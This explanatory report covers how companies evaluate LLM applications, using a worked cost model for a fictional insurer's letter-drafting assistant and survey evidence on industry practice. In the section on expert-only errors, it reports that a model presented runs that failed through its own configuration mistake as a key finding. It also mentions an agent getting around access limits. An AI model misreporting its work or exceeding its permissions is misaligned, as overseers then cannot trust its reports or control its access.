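# Evaluation as a bottleneck for enterprise AI applications, and how to make it reliable

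## What does it mean to evaluate an AI application?

Evaluating an AI system means finding out whether its output is good enough for a particular job. The systems that companies evaluate are mostly language-model applications, which are products built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text of its own. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the usual parts of these products besides the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that define the model's task, tone and limits. There is often a store of company documents, from which the application fetches relevant passages for the model to work from, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Filters may screen inputs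 and outputs. In some applications, called agents, the model takes several steps and uses tools, such as a database query, to finish a task.

One example of such an application, with invented figures, is a fictional insurer's claims assistant. It reads the claim file, looks up the customer's policy and drafts the letter to the customer on what the insurer will pay and why. It drafts 10,000 letters a month. A claims handler needs 12 minutes to write such a letter from scratch and 5 minutes to check a draft. Sending a wrong letter leads to the equivalent of 120 minutes of work in complaints, corrections and recovered payments. Nobody at the insurer yet knows how many of the drafts are wrong.

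### The model and the product

Developers of language models publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run on any model. MMLU, a well-known one, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. A high score is decent evidence of general knowledge and reasoning. But MMLU doesn't cover this insurer's policy wording, its rule that letters about a death need a senior colleague's signature, or what the assistant does when the document search returns last year's policy. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining a whole car under various driving conditions. The comparison fits simpler applications equally well.

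In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit, paired 17 organisations that had an application in use, or close to it, with specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons why a sound model does not guarantee a sound product. The first is context, because a hospital tolerates far fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk does. The second is complexity, because every data source and system that a company connects to the model adds another possible point of failure. Testers ran standard benchmarks on only 5 of the 17 applications, to check for risks that are similar across applications, such as toxic content or weak security. They did not use the benchmarks to check whether answers agreed with a company's own documents.

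van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, heard something similar from 19 people who build such products. Several consulted public leaderboards to narrow the choice of model, but none ran the big benchmark suites on the finished product, and one called them "bordering on useless" for the purpose.

Those are opinions and habits from small samples, but there are also measurements. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) made the same configuration change to three deployments of an application that has to recognise what a user wants. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on one, fell by 3.4 on another and did not change on the third. A result like that applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and data, and may not hold if any of them changes.

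The choice of model still matters. When the same team tested an office-automation agent, the average number of actions with a real effect ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 per run depending on the model, but only from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on the software framework around it. A leaderboard is therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist of models, but it cannot show whether the insurer's letters are right.

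### The parts of a test

IMDA compares testing to a school exam. The question paper is the test set, a fixed collection of inputs. The company runs the application on these inputs and grades the outputs. For the insurer, the test set might be 300 past claims. The answer key contains the reference answers, which people have agreed in advance are correct. A reference answer can be a whole letter, but a list of facts the letter must get right, such as the amount, the policy number and the appeal deadline, is often more useful.

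The grader is whatever decides if an output is acceptable. It can be an experienced claims handler, a short program that compares the amount in a claim letter with the amount in the payment system, or a second language model that checks the draft against written criteria (a model judge). Which one is suitable depends on the output. In *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, an older letter to developers, Andrew Ng separates tasks with one right answer, such as sending a customer's email to the right department, from free text with many good answers and many bad ones. A claim letter involves both, because the amount is either right or wrong, but a refusal can be worded fairly and clearly in many ways.

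Graders also make mistakes. They can pass a bad output, which is a false accept, or fail a good one, which is a false reject. One is usually worse than the other. Suppose the insurer sends every letter that an automated grader passes and has a handler check every letter that it fails. Then each false accept loses the insurer 120 minutes and each false reject loses it 5 minutes on a needless check, so one false accept wastes as much time as 24 false rejects. A single figure for how often the grader is right would not show this difference.

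Offline evaluation is testing on a test set, usually before release. Online evaluation is grading output from real use after release. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. Commey (2026) explains in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that offline tests catch the failures a team already knows about, while online evaluation can reveal failures nobody thought to test for. But with online evaluation, customers encounter those failures before the team does, and live output usually has no answer key.

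Monitoring means continuously watching an application in use for faults, costs and changes in quality. Some writers define it more broadly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, counts any measurement after deployment as monitoring, which would include online evaluation. The paper's argument for monitoring is hard to dispute: tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do.

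To find out why an output is wrong, you need the trace, which is the stored record of the steps, tool calls and outputs in one run. If a letter names the wrong amount, the trace may show that the assistant fetched an outdated policy and reported its terms accurately, in which case the document search needs fixing. But a trace records only what the application did and wrote. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. To confirm that the booking exists, you have to check the airline's database.

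### Quality, observation, number, threshold

When a team complains that its evaluation does not work, the complaint can be about very different things. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish four that people tend to confuse: constructs (the quality wanted), measurements (the way someone observes it), metrics (the number computed from the observations) and criteria (the threshold that counts as good enough).

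The insurer wants each letter to tell the customer correctly and clearly where they stand. A handler checks each draft against the claim file and marks factual errors. The score is the share of drafts with none, and the threshold might be 98%.

The handler marks only errors of fact, so an accurate but incomprehensible letter passes, even though clarity is part of the quality being evaluated. The pilot in Singapore revealed a subtler version of this problem. Many testing tools offer a score for "faithfulness", the agreement between an output and its source documents. AI Verify Foundation points out that such a score may count statements that the source supports or statements that the source does not contradict. If the assistant adds a promise that the money will arrive within five working days, and the claim file contains nothing about timing, the letter fails under the first definition and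 passes under the second, though both scores are called "faithfulness".

The number can mislead even when the observations are sound, because it may give equal weight to mistakes that differ in importance. A summary's quality score may weight every key point in the source equally, but omitting the polyp count from a summary of a colonoscopy (bowel examination) report can make the whole summary worthless. Similarly, a count of the insurer's errors gives a misspelt street name the same weight as an overpayment of thousands.

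No test can determine what the threshold should be. IMDA says that no universal baseline exists and that each organisation has to set its own, because a medical diagnosis tool needs higher accuracy than a general enquiry desk. The insurer's 98% is therefore a business decision, which should be based on the consequences of errors rather than copied from another firm's product.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

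To test ordinary software, programmers choose an input, write down the expected output and have the computer check that the program produces it. If a claim is for 1,000 euros and the customer bears the first 200, the payment module must return 800, and must still do so after every change to the program. A language-model application still needs these tests for its ordinary code, but the assumptions behind them don't hold for the text the model writes.

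An AI application can give different outputs for the same input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, called a token, and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Even then, the outputs of models offered over the internet vary, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, explains. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that in the laboratory's test, 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

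The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can alter its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum the 0.1 vanishes because it is too small to register beside 10²⁰. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, affects the order of the additions inside the model. This usually makes no visible difference. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can have the same effect, and that models that reason at length before answering are especially prone to it. For the insurer,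 a draft that passes once shows that the assistant can get that claim right, but only repeated runs can show how often it does.

Many different outputs can also be right. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital" mean the same thing, as Commey notes, but a letter-by-letter comparison would fail one of them. Even numerical answers can be hard to grade. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce published research results, a Claude model at first scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991 and further digits. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, it scored 95%. What counts as a good answer also often depends on a requirement that nobody wrote down. Two handlers may well discover that they understand "Explain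 the decision in plain language" differently only when they grade the same letter and disagree.

Changes are also harder to contain in an AI application than in ordinary software. A well-built program confines a change to one module, so its author has some idea of what to retest. A change to a prompt can affect any part of the output, because the model reads the whole prompt before writing anything. Commey added generic rules, the kind of all-purpose advice developers add in the hope of better answers, to the prompts of two small models. On a test of whether answers cited and used their sources properly, one model fell from 26 correct out of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about output format, meanwhile, improved both models at extracting data. The models are now old and weak and the test sets tiny, so the size of that fall is a poor guide to current products. But the finding that prompt changes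 can do harm is harder to dismiss, because Grynets and colleagues also saw one change help in one place and hurt in another, by smaller margins.

The model's supplier can cause the same kind of problem even if the insurer changes nothing, because suppliers sometimes update their models without announcing a new version. The practical solution is to rerun the entire test set after every change. Engineers call this regression testing, where a regression is something that used to work and no longer does.

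### A result that someone can act on

This work is worthwhile only if it informs a decision. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing evaluations, treats testing as a source of evidence that a system can meet an organisation's goals while limiting harm. For most applications, the choice is whether to release the system, release it with human review (a person checks each output before it takes effect), or not release it.

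The insurer's best choice depends on the error rate. Writing every letter by hand takes 2,000 hours a month. If the insurer sends every draft unchecked and 1% are wrong, the 100 bad letters create 200 hours of work, so the assistant saves 1,800 hours. If 10% are wrong, the 1,000 bad letters create 2,000 hours of work and leave no saving. Checking every draft takes about 833 hours, plus the time to repair the bad ones, so review isn't worthwhile at the 1% error rate but is at 10%, at least if the handlers catch the errors. If more than seven in twelve drafts needed a complete rewrite, checking and rewriting would take longer than writing the letters by hand, and the insurer should not use the assistant.

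The insurer can also work out how precise its test must be from the decision it has to make, which is whether a handler should review the letters. It needs to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 10%, but not 1.0% from 1.2%. If the law or company rules required a handler to approve every letter, the error rate would no longer affect that decision, though it would still affect whether the assistant saves time. The decision may also differ by type of letter. If the assistant is nearly always right on simple payments but often wrong on refusals, the insurer could let it send payment letters by itself and leave refusals to a handler, but only if the insurer has graded the two types separately.

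## Why is AI output often hard to check, and what does checking cost?

To decide whether its handlers should review the drafts, the insurer needs to know how many are wrong, and someone has to find the errors first. In most business writing, that takes a knowledgeable person and a fair amount of time. This is true for several reasons, all of which can apply to a single document.

### What makes output hard to check

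Many tasks, such as summarising customers' emails, have no single right answer that a program could look for, so a person has to read the new output every time the application changes. Andrew Ng calls it impractical to have experts do this after every tweak in his letter *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*. For the insurer, checking 300 test letters at 5 minutes each takes 25 hours, so testing ten versions of a prompt would occupy one handler for more than six weeks.

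Some errors are visible only to an expert. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. One task was to run a small experiment on other models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra allowed those models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even if every number in such a write-up is accurate, a reader has to know how this sort of experiment goes wrong to spot the mistake. Similarly, a letter from the insurer could quote the right clause of the right policy but leave out a later amendment that changes it for this customer.

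As models improve, this problem may account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, had early access to one of the newest models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he finds that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. If the easy mistakes disappear first, fewer errors will remain, but a junior employee will find a smaller share of them.

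Experts also disagree about how good a piece of work is. The best evidence comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built from their own work. The outputs include slide decks, spreadsheets and design files as well as text. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had produced them, although the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed on the result 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When other experts re-examined work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, about 23% of their ratings favoured the model.

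The GDPval graders considered style and layout as well as correctness, so claims handlers would surely agree more often than the graders did on whether an amount is right. Judging whether a refusal is clear and fair is more like the graders' task. If two handlers disagree about one letter in ten, the insurer can't tell whether its assistant meets a 98% threshold until the handlers agree on what counts as an error.

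In many businesses, people find out whether a piece of work was right only months later. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent whose developers learn about mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. If a customer of the fictional insurer takes three months to appeal against a wrong refusal, the assistant has drafted another 30,000 letters in the meantime, perhaps with the same fault. The insurer is also less likely to hear about overpayments than underpayments, because customers who receive too much mostly keep quiet.

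Long outputs are harder to check when a single error can spoil the whole. A report on a company that a client wants to buy might contain 200 factual statements. If each statement has a 99.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real errors tend to cluster, which would leave more reports free of them, but the reader doesn't know where the clusters are and has to check everything. Epoch's results show that work can meet most of its requirements and still be unacceptable. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and someone still had to work out which requirements had not been met.

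### Code, where machines do much of the checking

Software is the main exception. A compiler, which translates code into processor instructions, rejects code that breaks the language's rules, usually within seconds or minutes. A test suite then checks the program's results. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case where such fast checks exist. An agent can write a program, see it fail and correct it many times before a person looks at it.

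These tools find only certain kinds of fault. A payment module that pays the same claim twice may compile, run smoothly and pass every test if nobody thought to test for double payment. Programmers call this a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks a rule everyone took for granted. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

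Formal verification goes further than testing because it proves mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input. Until 2026, this took experts years, so hardly anyone did it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs use).

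The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of automatically generated input to see if it crashes. According to OpenNET's report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which are exact mathematical statements of what to prove. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. It found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, and the finished proofs were about 180 million lines long.

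That was more than anyone could read, but another program checked the proofs. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why this is safe even if the model sometimes writes nonsense. A proof checker is a small program that people have verified separately, and it rejects any invalid proof, so the model has to try again.

All this depended on someone first stating exactly what to check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property was that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of any check its programmers had built in. The guarantee covers 239 specified entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, and it holds within a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. "Does not crash" is an unusually convenient requirement because it is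 much the same for every program. But meeting it doesn't establish that a program does its job, since a library for opening photographs could turn every picture black without crashing.

Proving something closer to "does its job" takes more specification. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved that the software behind the Signal messaging app has certain security properties, such as protecting past messages if someone later steals a key. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that the proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 lines that specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. If those lines are wrong, the proofs establish the wrong thing. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the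 bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the two projects support it.

The insurer can similarly specify part of a claim letter. A short program can confirm that the amount equals the assessed loss minus the customer's own share, up to the policy limit. But a handler still has to read the letter to judge whether the owner of a stolen bicycle took "reasonable care" of it, or whether a customer will understand why the insurer refused to pay, because nobody can write a formula for either.

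### When review pays

Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong. With the insurer's figures of 5 minutes to check a draft, 12 to rewrite a wrong one and 120 to deal with a wrong letter that goes out, the average time per draft is:

with review: 5 + 12p minutes

without review: 120p minutes

The two are equal when 5 = 108p, or p ≈ 4.6%. Review saves time only if the error rate is higher than this.

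So the insurer needs to know p to decide whether to review the letters. If p is 1% and it reviews all 10,000 letters to be safe, it wastes about 650 hours a month. If p is 10% and it reviews none, it wastes about 970. Mistakes near the threshold waste much less time. Reviewing at 4% wastes about 110 hours a month, and not reviewing at 5% wastes about 70.

An average error rate across all letters can also mislead. Suppose 80% of the letters are simple payments, of which 1% are wrong, and 20% are refusals, of which 15% are wrong. The overall error rate is 3.8%, which is below the threshold and seems to justify sending every letter unchecked. That would take an average of 4.6 minutes per letter. Having handlers review only the refusals would reduce the average to 2.3 minutes and save more than 370 hours a month.

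The 120 minutes per wrong letter is the weakest number in the model. It is an average, so it doesn't distinguish many small errors from one disaster, and it leaves out fines and lawsuits. It also counts only work that comes back to the insurer, so a customer who believes a wrong refusal and never complains adds no minutes, however much money the customer loses. An insurer that cares about those customers should count their losses too, which would raise the figure and lower the error rate at which review becomes worthwhile. At 240 minutes per wrong letter, that rate would be about 2.2%.

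### How long review takes

The insurer's five minutes are hypothetical, but GDPval measured how long experts took to assess a piece of work. Software recorded an average of 109 minutes. Experts reported their own times for doing the same work from scratch, which averaged 404 minutes. Other experts checked those times, but self-reported times are weaker evidence than recorded ones.

Patwardhan and colleagues use these numbers in a calculation much like the insurer's. An expert lets the model try the task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. With w as the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human's, the expected time is:

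model's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the work by hand

GPT-5 finished tasks in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster than the experts, and its w was 39%. Adding 109 minutes for checking and 0.61 × 404 minutes for experts to redo failed work brings the average to about 360 minutes per task, which reduces the speed-up from 90-fold to 1.12-fold. Letting the model try again after each failure raises it to 1.39-fold. With the older GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, experts who tried the model once would have taken longer than without it.

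The 1.12 estimate is sensitive to the 404 minutes that the experts reported spending on the work. If they really needed less than about 290, a single attempt with GPT-5 would have saved no time. Other assumptions make the estimate too pessimistic. It counts any work that lost to the human's as useless, though the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work was that it was acceptable but weaker. It also leaves out the time that companies spend reviewing work by people. But it doesn't include the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures.

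GPT-5 is now an old model, and its successors would no doubt win more often. But by the same formula, even if a model's work were good enough every time, experts who still spent 109 minutes checking it would work only about 3.6 times as fast as without the model. To go faster than that, companies have to make review quicker or do less of it.

Epoch removed basic charts from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one at the first attempt most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. The remaining tasks are harder to hand over. When Hong (2026) tested newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met the standard for Epoch's employees. These results come from a single research organisation's tasks, so they are weak evidence about claim letters, but this kind of work still needs review even with the newest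 models.

When AI can produce output with very little effort, a backlog of checks can build up. In spring 2026, Anthropic had its Claude Mythos Preview model search more than a thousand open-source projects for security flaws. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. By then, Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, leaving more than 4,000 unchecked. They found that 90.6% of the flaws they assessed were real, but only 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck.

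For ordinary office work, much of the evidence comes from surveys. The best known is about "workslop", AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance", as quoted in Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). The coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford laboratory surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% said they had come across workslop in the past month and that each case took them just under two hours. Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers* puts the cost at about $186 a month per worker, based on respondents' stated salaries.

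Respondents estimated those two hours from memory and had to guess which work AI had written, so they may well have counted poor work that colleagues wrote themselves. Elsewhere, BetterUp gives the sample as 1,004 and reports workers' impression that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. BetterUp has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells training as the remedy. Knowing how much of this burden is new would require comparing it with the time people spent on each other's poor work before AI.

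A survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, has similar limits. According to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026), more than 1,100 US users of AI at work reported spending an average of about four and a half hours a week repairing its output, while 92% said it made them more productive. Both can be true, since someone who saves eight hours and spends four and a half on repairs still gains three and a half. The surveys are decent evidence that many people find checking and repairing AI output a burden, but the insurer should time its own handlers before using a number in its calculation.

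### When reviewers miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that handlers catch every error. Suppose they miss 30% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration. They then rewrite 70% of the wrong letters, at 12 minutes each, and the other 30% go out and cost 120 minutes each:

5 + 0.7 × 12p + 0.3 × 120p = 5 + 44.4p minutes

This equals 120p when p is about 6.6%, so review is worthwhile only if the error rate is higher than that. Writing a letter by hand takes 12 minutes, assuming handlers make no mistakes.

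| Share of drafts that are wrong | Sent unchecked | Reviewed, all errors caught | Reviewed, 30% of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 min | 5.1 min | 5.4 min |
| 5% | 6.0 min | 5.6 min | 7.2 min |
| 10% | 12.0 min | 6.2 min | 9.4 min |
| 20% | 24.0 min | 7.4 min | 13.9 min |

At an error rate of 5%, review pays if the handlers are perfect and doesn't if they miss 30% of the errors.

For this part of the decision, the insurer needs only the share of drafts that handlers correct, which it can get from its records. Review takes 5 minutes per draft and saves 108 minutes for every error a handler catches, so it saves time overall if handlers correct more than 5 in 108 drafts (again 4.6%), whatever share of the errors they miss.

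The insurer can't tell from the records whether to use the assistant at all. Suppose 20% of drafts are wrong and handlers catch 70% of the errors. The insurer sees corrections to 14% of drafts, calculates that each letter takes an average of 6.7 minutes, and concludes that the assistant saves more than 5 minutes per letter. But missed errors raise the actual average to 13.9 minutes, which is longer than writing the letters by hand. When handlers miss 30% of errors, the assistant stops saving time once about 16% of its drafts are wrong, compared with about 58% if they caught every error.

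Even careful handlers can miss errors. A handler who has just read fifty good drafts has reason to expect the next one to be good, and nothing in a fluent letter shows that something is missing from it. A wrong amount at least appears on the page, but the handler has to go back to the policy to notice an amendment the assistant overlooked, and five minutes may not be enough for that. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

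The insurer can measure its handlers' miss rate by planting errors. It takes letters it knows are correct, puts mistakes into some of them, mixes them in with the day's drafts and counts how many of the mistakes the handlers find. It must also make sure that none of these letters reaches a customer. The planted mistakes have to resemble the assistant's real ones, including omissions. If they are all misspelt names and wrong totals, the test will understate the handlers' miss rate.

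Once the insurer stops reviewing a type of letter, it stops learning how often the assistant gets it wrong. Handlers could check a random sample of 200 letters a month in about 17 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for all 10,000. If 2% of the letters are wrong, a careful check of the sample would find about four errors. That is too few to distinguish a 2% error rate from 3%, but a jump to 10% would show up as about 20 errors.

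## How do companies test their AI applications now?

Companies test their AI applications mostly by having people read the output. The most detailed evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who studied agents that organisations already use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 such agents and collected 306 survey responses, keeping the 86 that were about systems in production or in a pilot. Only 31 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods, and they could choose more than one. Of those 31, 74% reported using human checking, 52% model judges and 42% fixed rules. A fixed rule for the insurer might be that the amount in a letter can't exceed the policy limit.

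Human checking in this survey includes experts who grade outputs during development and staff who approve an agent's suggestions in daily work. In the survey, 39% used both human checking and a model judge. Every interviewed team that had a model judge also used human checking.

These percentages are rough. The 74% represents 23 of 31 respondents, and even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Only three more respondents used model judges than fixed rules. The sample also wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues found respondents through events and an online course at UC Berkeley, social media and their own professional networks. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Since the study concentrates on agents that reached users, it also provides little evidence about teams whose tests never gave anyone the confidence to launch.

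An earlier study at Microsoft found a similar reliance on people. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 employees and emailed a survey to 12,878. They received 332 responses (less than 3%), of which only 182 were about language models. Among the respondents, 76.6% mentioned manual effort in evaluation, and 50.6% had adopted model judges.

Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures. They cite the study as finding that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but in the original that figure is a share of respondents. They also write that only 36.3% of teams have proper evaluation mechanisms, which nearly reverses the original, where the figure appears alongside the complaint that teams lack such mechanisms or use them inconsistently.

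Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no test set, meaning a set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. One reason for not having a test set is that it may fit only one customer. A company that sells communication agents told the researchers that each client has its own tools and local way of speaking, so a standard set would be of little use.

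Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job, and 26% said there was no meaningful baseline. Some agents replace a mixture of staff procedures and old software whose error rate nobody had measured. The insurer also lacks a baseline if it has never counted the mistakes in letters its handlers wrote themselves.

### Limiting what the agent can do

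A team that can't show how often its agent is right can still release it if a wrong step does little harm. Pan and colleagues found that many agents reach users this way despite limited testing. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own work.

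Teams also restrict what their agents can access. Six of the teams interviewed let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents investigates computer outages and proposes a fix, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams run their agents in a sandbox, a copy of the system separate from the live one, and one of them moves the agent's code to the live system only after it passes software checks. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reports that the agent can get around those limits when documents and tools have conflicting permissions.

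These limits make errors less harmful but not less frequent. If the insurer's assistant can draft letters but not send them or change a payment, its wrong drafts still take up handlers' time, and handlers may miss some of them. The study's findings about these limits are the most likely to be out of date, because models have become much better at long tasks since 2025.

The insurance agent mentioned earlier, which helps clinicians get approval for patients' treatment, shows why a team might want such limits. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. There was no public data to test it on, so the team needed months to collect and label its own.

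The team looks for mistakes without waiting for financial losses or delayed approvals to reveal them. A model judge gives each response a confidence score, and experts check the responses with low scores. They also check a random sample of those with high scores, because high scores can be wrong. Suppose the insurer copied this system and its judge gave high scores to 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly letters, and 2% of those 8,000 were wrong. A 5% sample would be 400 letters, which handlers could check in about 33 hours. They would find around eight errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but about 152 wrong letters would still go out.

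### From a set of questions to a release

Teams that build a test set tend to do it in a similar way. Pan and colleagues saw teams in human resources, computer infrastructure and data analysis write a "golden" set of questions with agreed answers, collect real exchanges with users, and have experts review these and add to the set. Of the five interviewed teams with a test set, four built it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth had experts label everything from scratch.

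One team in the study makes an assistant for cloud engineers and business staff. The team worked with experts to create test cases and check the assistant's answers, which include configurations for dealing with incidents in live systems. Now that the assistant is in use, the team also sends low-confidence answers to the experts and samples the rest.

Large companies add more steps before a release. Engineers on one Microsoft product team told Nahar and colleagues that they run an automated offline evaluation every day to track general quality. They keep their red-team tests, which try to provoke harmful or forbidden output, in the same code so that they can easily run both. When they change the model, they have to repeat the whole offline evaluation and the red-teaming, then get approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board before they can start an A/B test with users.

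Every Microsoft team interviewed also used canary releases, in which a new version goes first to a small group, often the company's own staff, and reaches more people only if nothing goes wrong. One employee recalled that an early canary release was "not good" and "pretty buggy". The offline tests evidently hadn't prevented that, and about half of the survey respondents reported a large gap between offline and online measurements.

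Even after release, it can be hard to tell whether the output is good. Few users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Privacy rules often prevent Microsoft's developers from reading customers' conversations, so some teams have a model read them and report only a score. Another team planned to measure how much users changed the model's text before using it. The insurer could do this easily by comparing each draft with the letter the handler sends, but the comparison would miss any error the handler overlooks.

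Simple feedback can also be too vague for specialised work. A practitioner working on legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that answers can go wrong in very specific ways, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which one occurred.

### Scores that don't lead to a repair

Knowing that something is wrong may not help a team fix it. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. Between February and May 2025, they held 19 interviews with practitioners at organisations ranging from tiny start-ups to very large companies, and found the gap in 17 of the interviews. The practitioners had scores and complaints, but often couldn't tell whether the problem came from the prompt, the document search, the model or some combination of these.

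One participant's team measured groundedness, or how well the source documents support the answers. When she asked what would happen if the score was 0.5, the best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would make the company withdraw the product. In another team, a tester found a chatbot patronising. The complaint was legitimate, but the developers didn't know whether to change the tone of the prompt, the length of the answers or the whole course of the conversation.

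These cases need different remedies. The groundedness team measured its system without deciding what it would do about the result, so it had no threshold for acting. More technical knowledge wouldn't solve that. The chatbot team wanted to act but didn't know what was causing the problem.

Finding the cause of errors by trial and error can take a long time. Suppose the insurer's assistant gets 36 of 300 test letters wrong, and the insurer wants to try three prompts, three search settings and three models. Grading the test set takes 25 hours per combination, so grading all 27 combinations takes 675 hours. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. Starting from the current version, the insurer would test only seven combinations, which takes 175 hours. But this method can miss a problem that disappears only when two things change together, and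 one of their participants blamed such interactions.

The insurer could start with the 36 failures. It gives the assistant the correct policy documents by hand, reruns those letters and has a handler grade them, which takes three hours. If 25 of the letters are now right, the document search is probably the main cause. The output varies, so some letters may be right by chance, and each is worth running several times. After the repair, the insurer reruns the full test set as usual.

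Traces can shorten the search further. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 355 papers, recounts the case of Anthropic's Research feature, in which several agents search for information in parallel. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the agents wrote poor queries, chose poor sources or had trouble with their tools. Once they added tracing to the live product, they could locate the failures and fix the causes.

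This suggests that part of the gap comes from missing records and could close as more teams keep them, although it is only one case, from a company with far more expertise than most. A trace is most useful when the failure happened at an identifiable step. It would help much less with the patronising chatbot, where every step may have worked as intended.

### Is informal inspection good enough?

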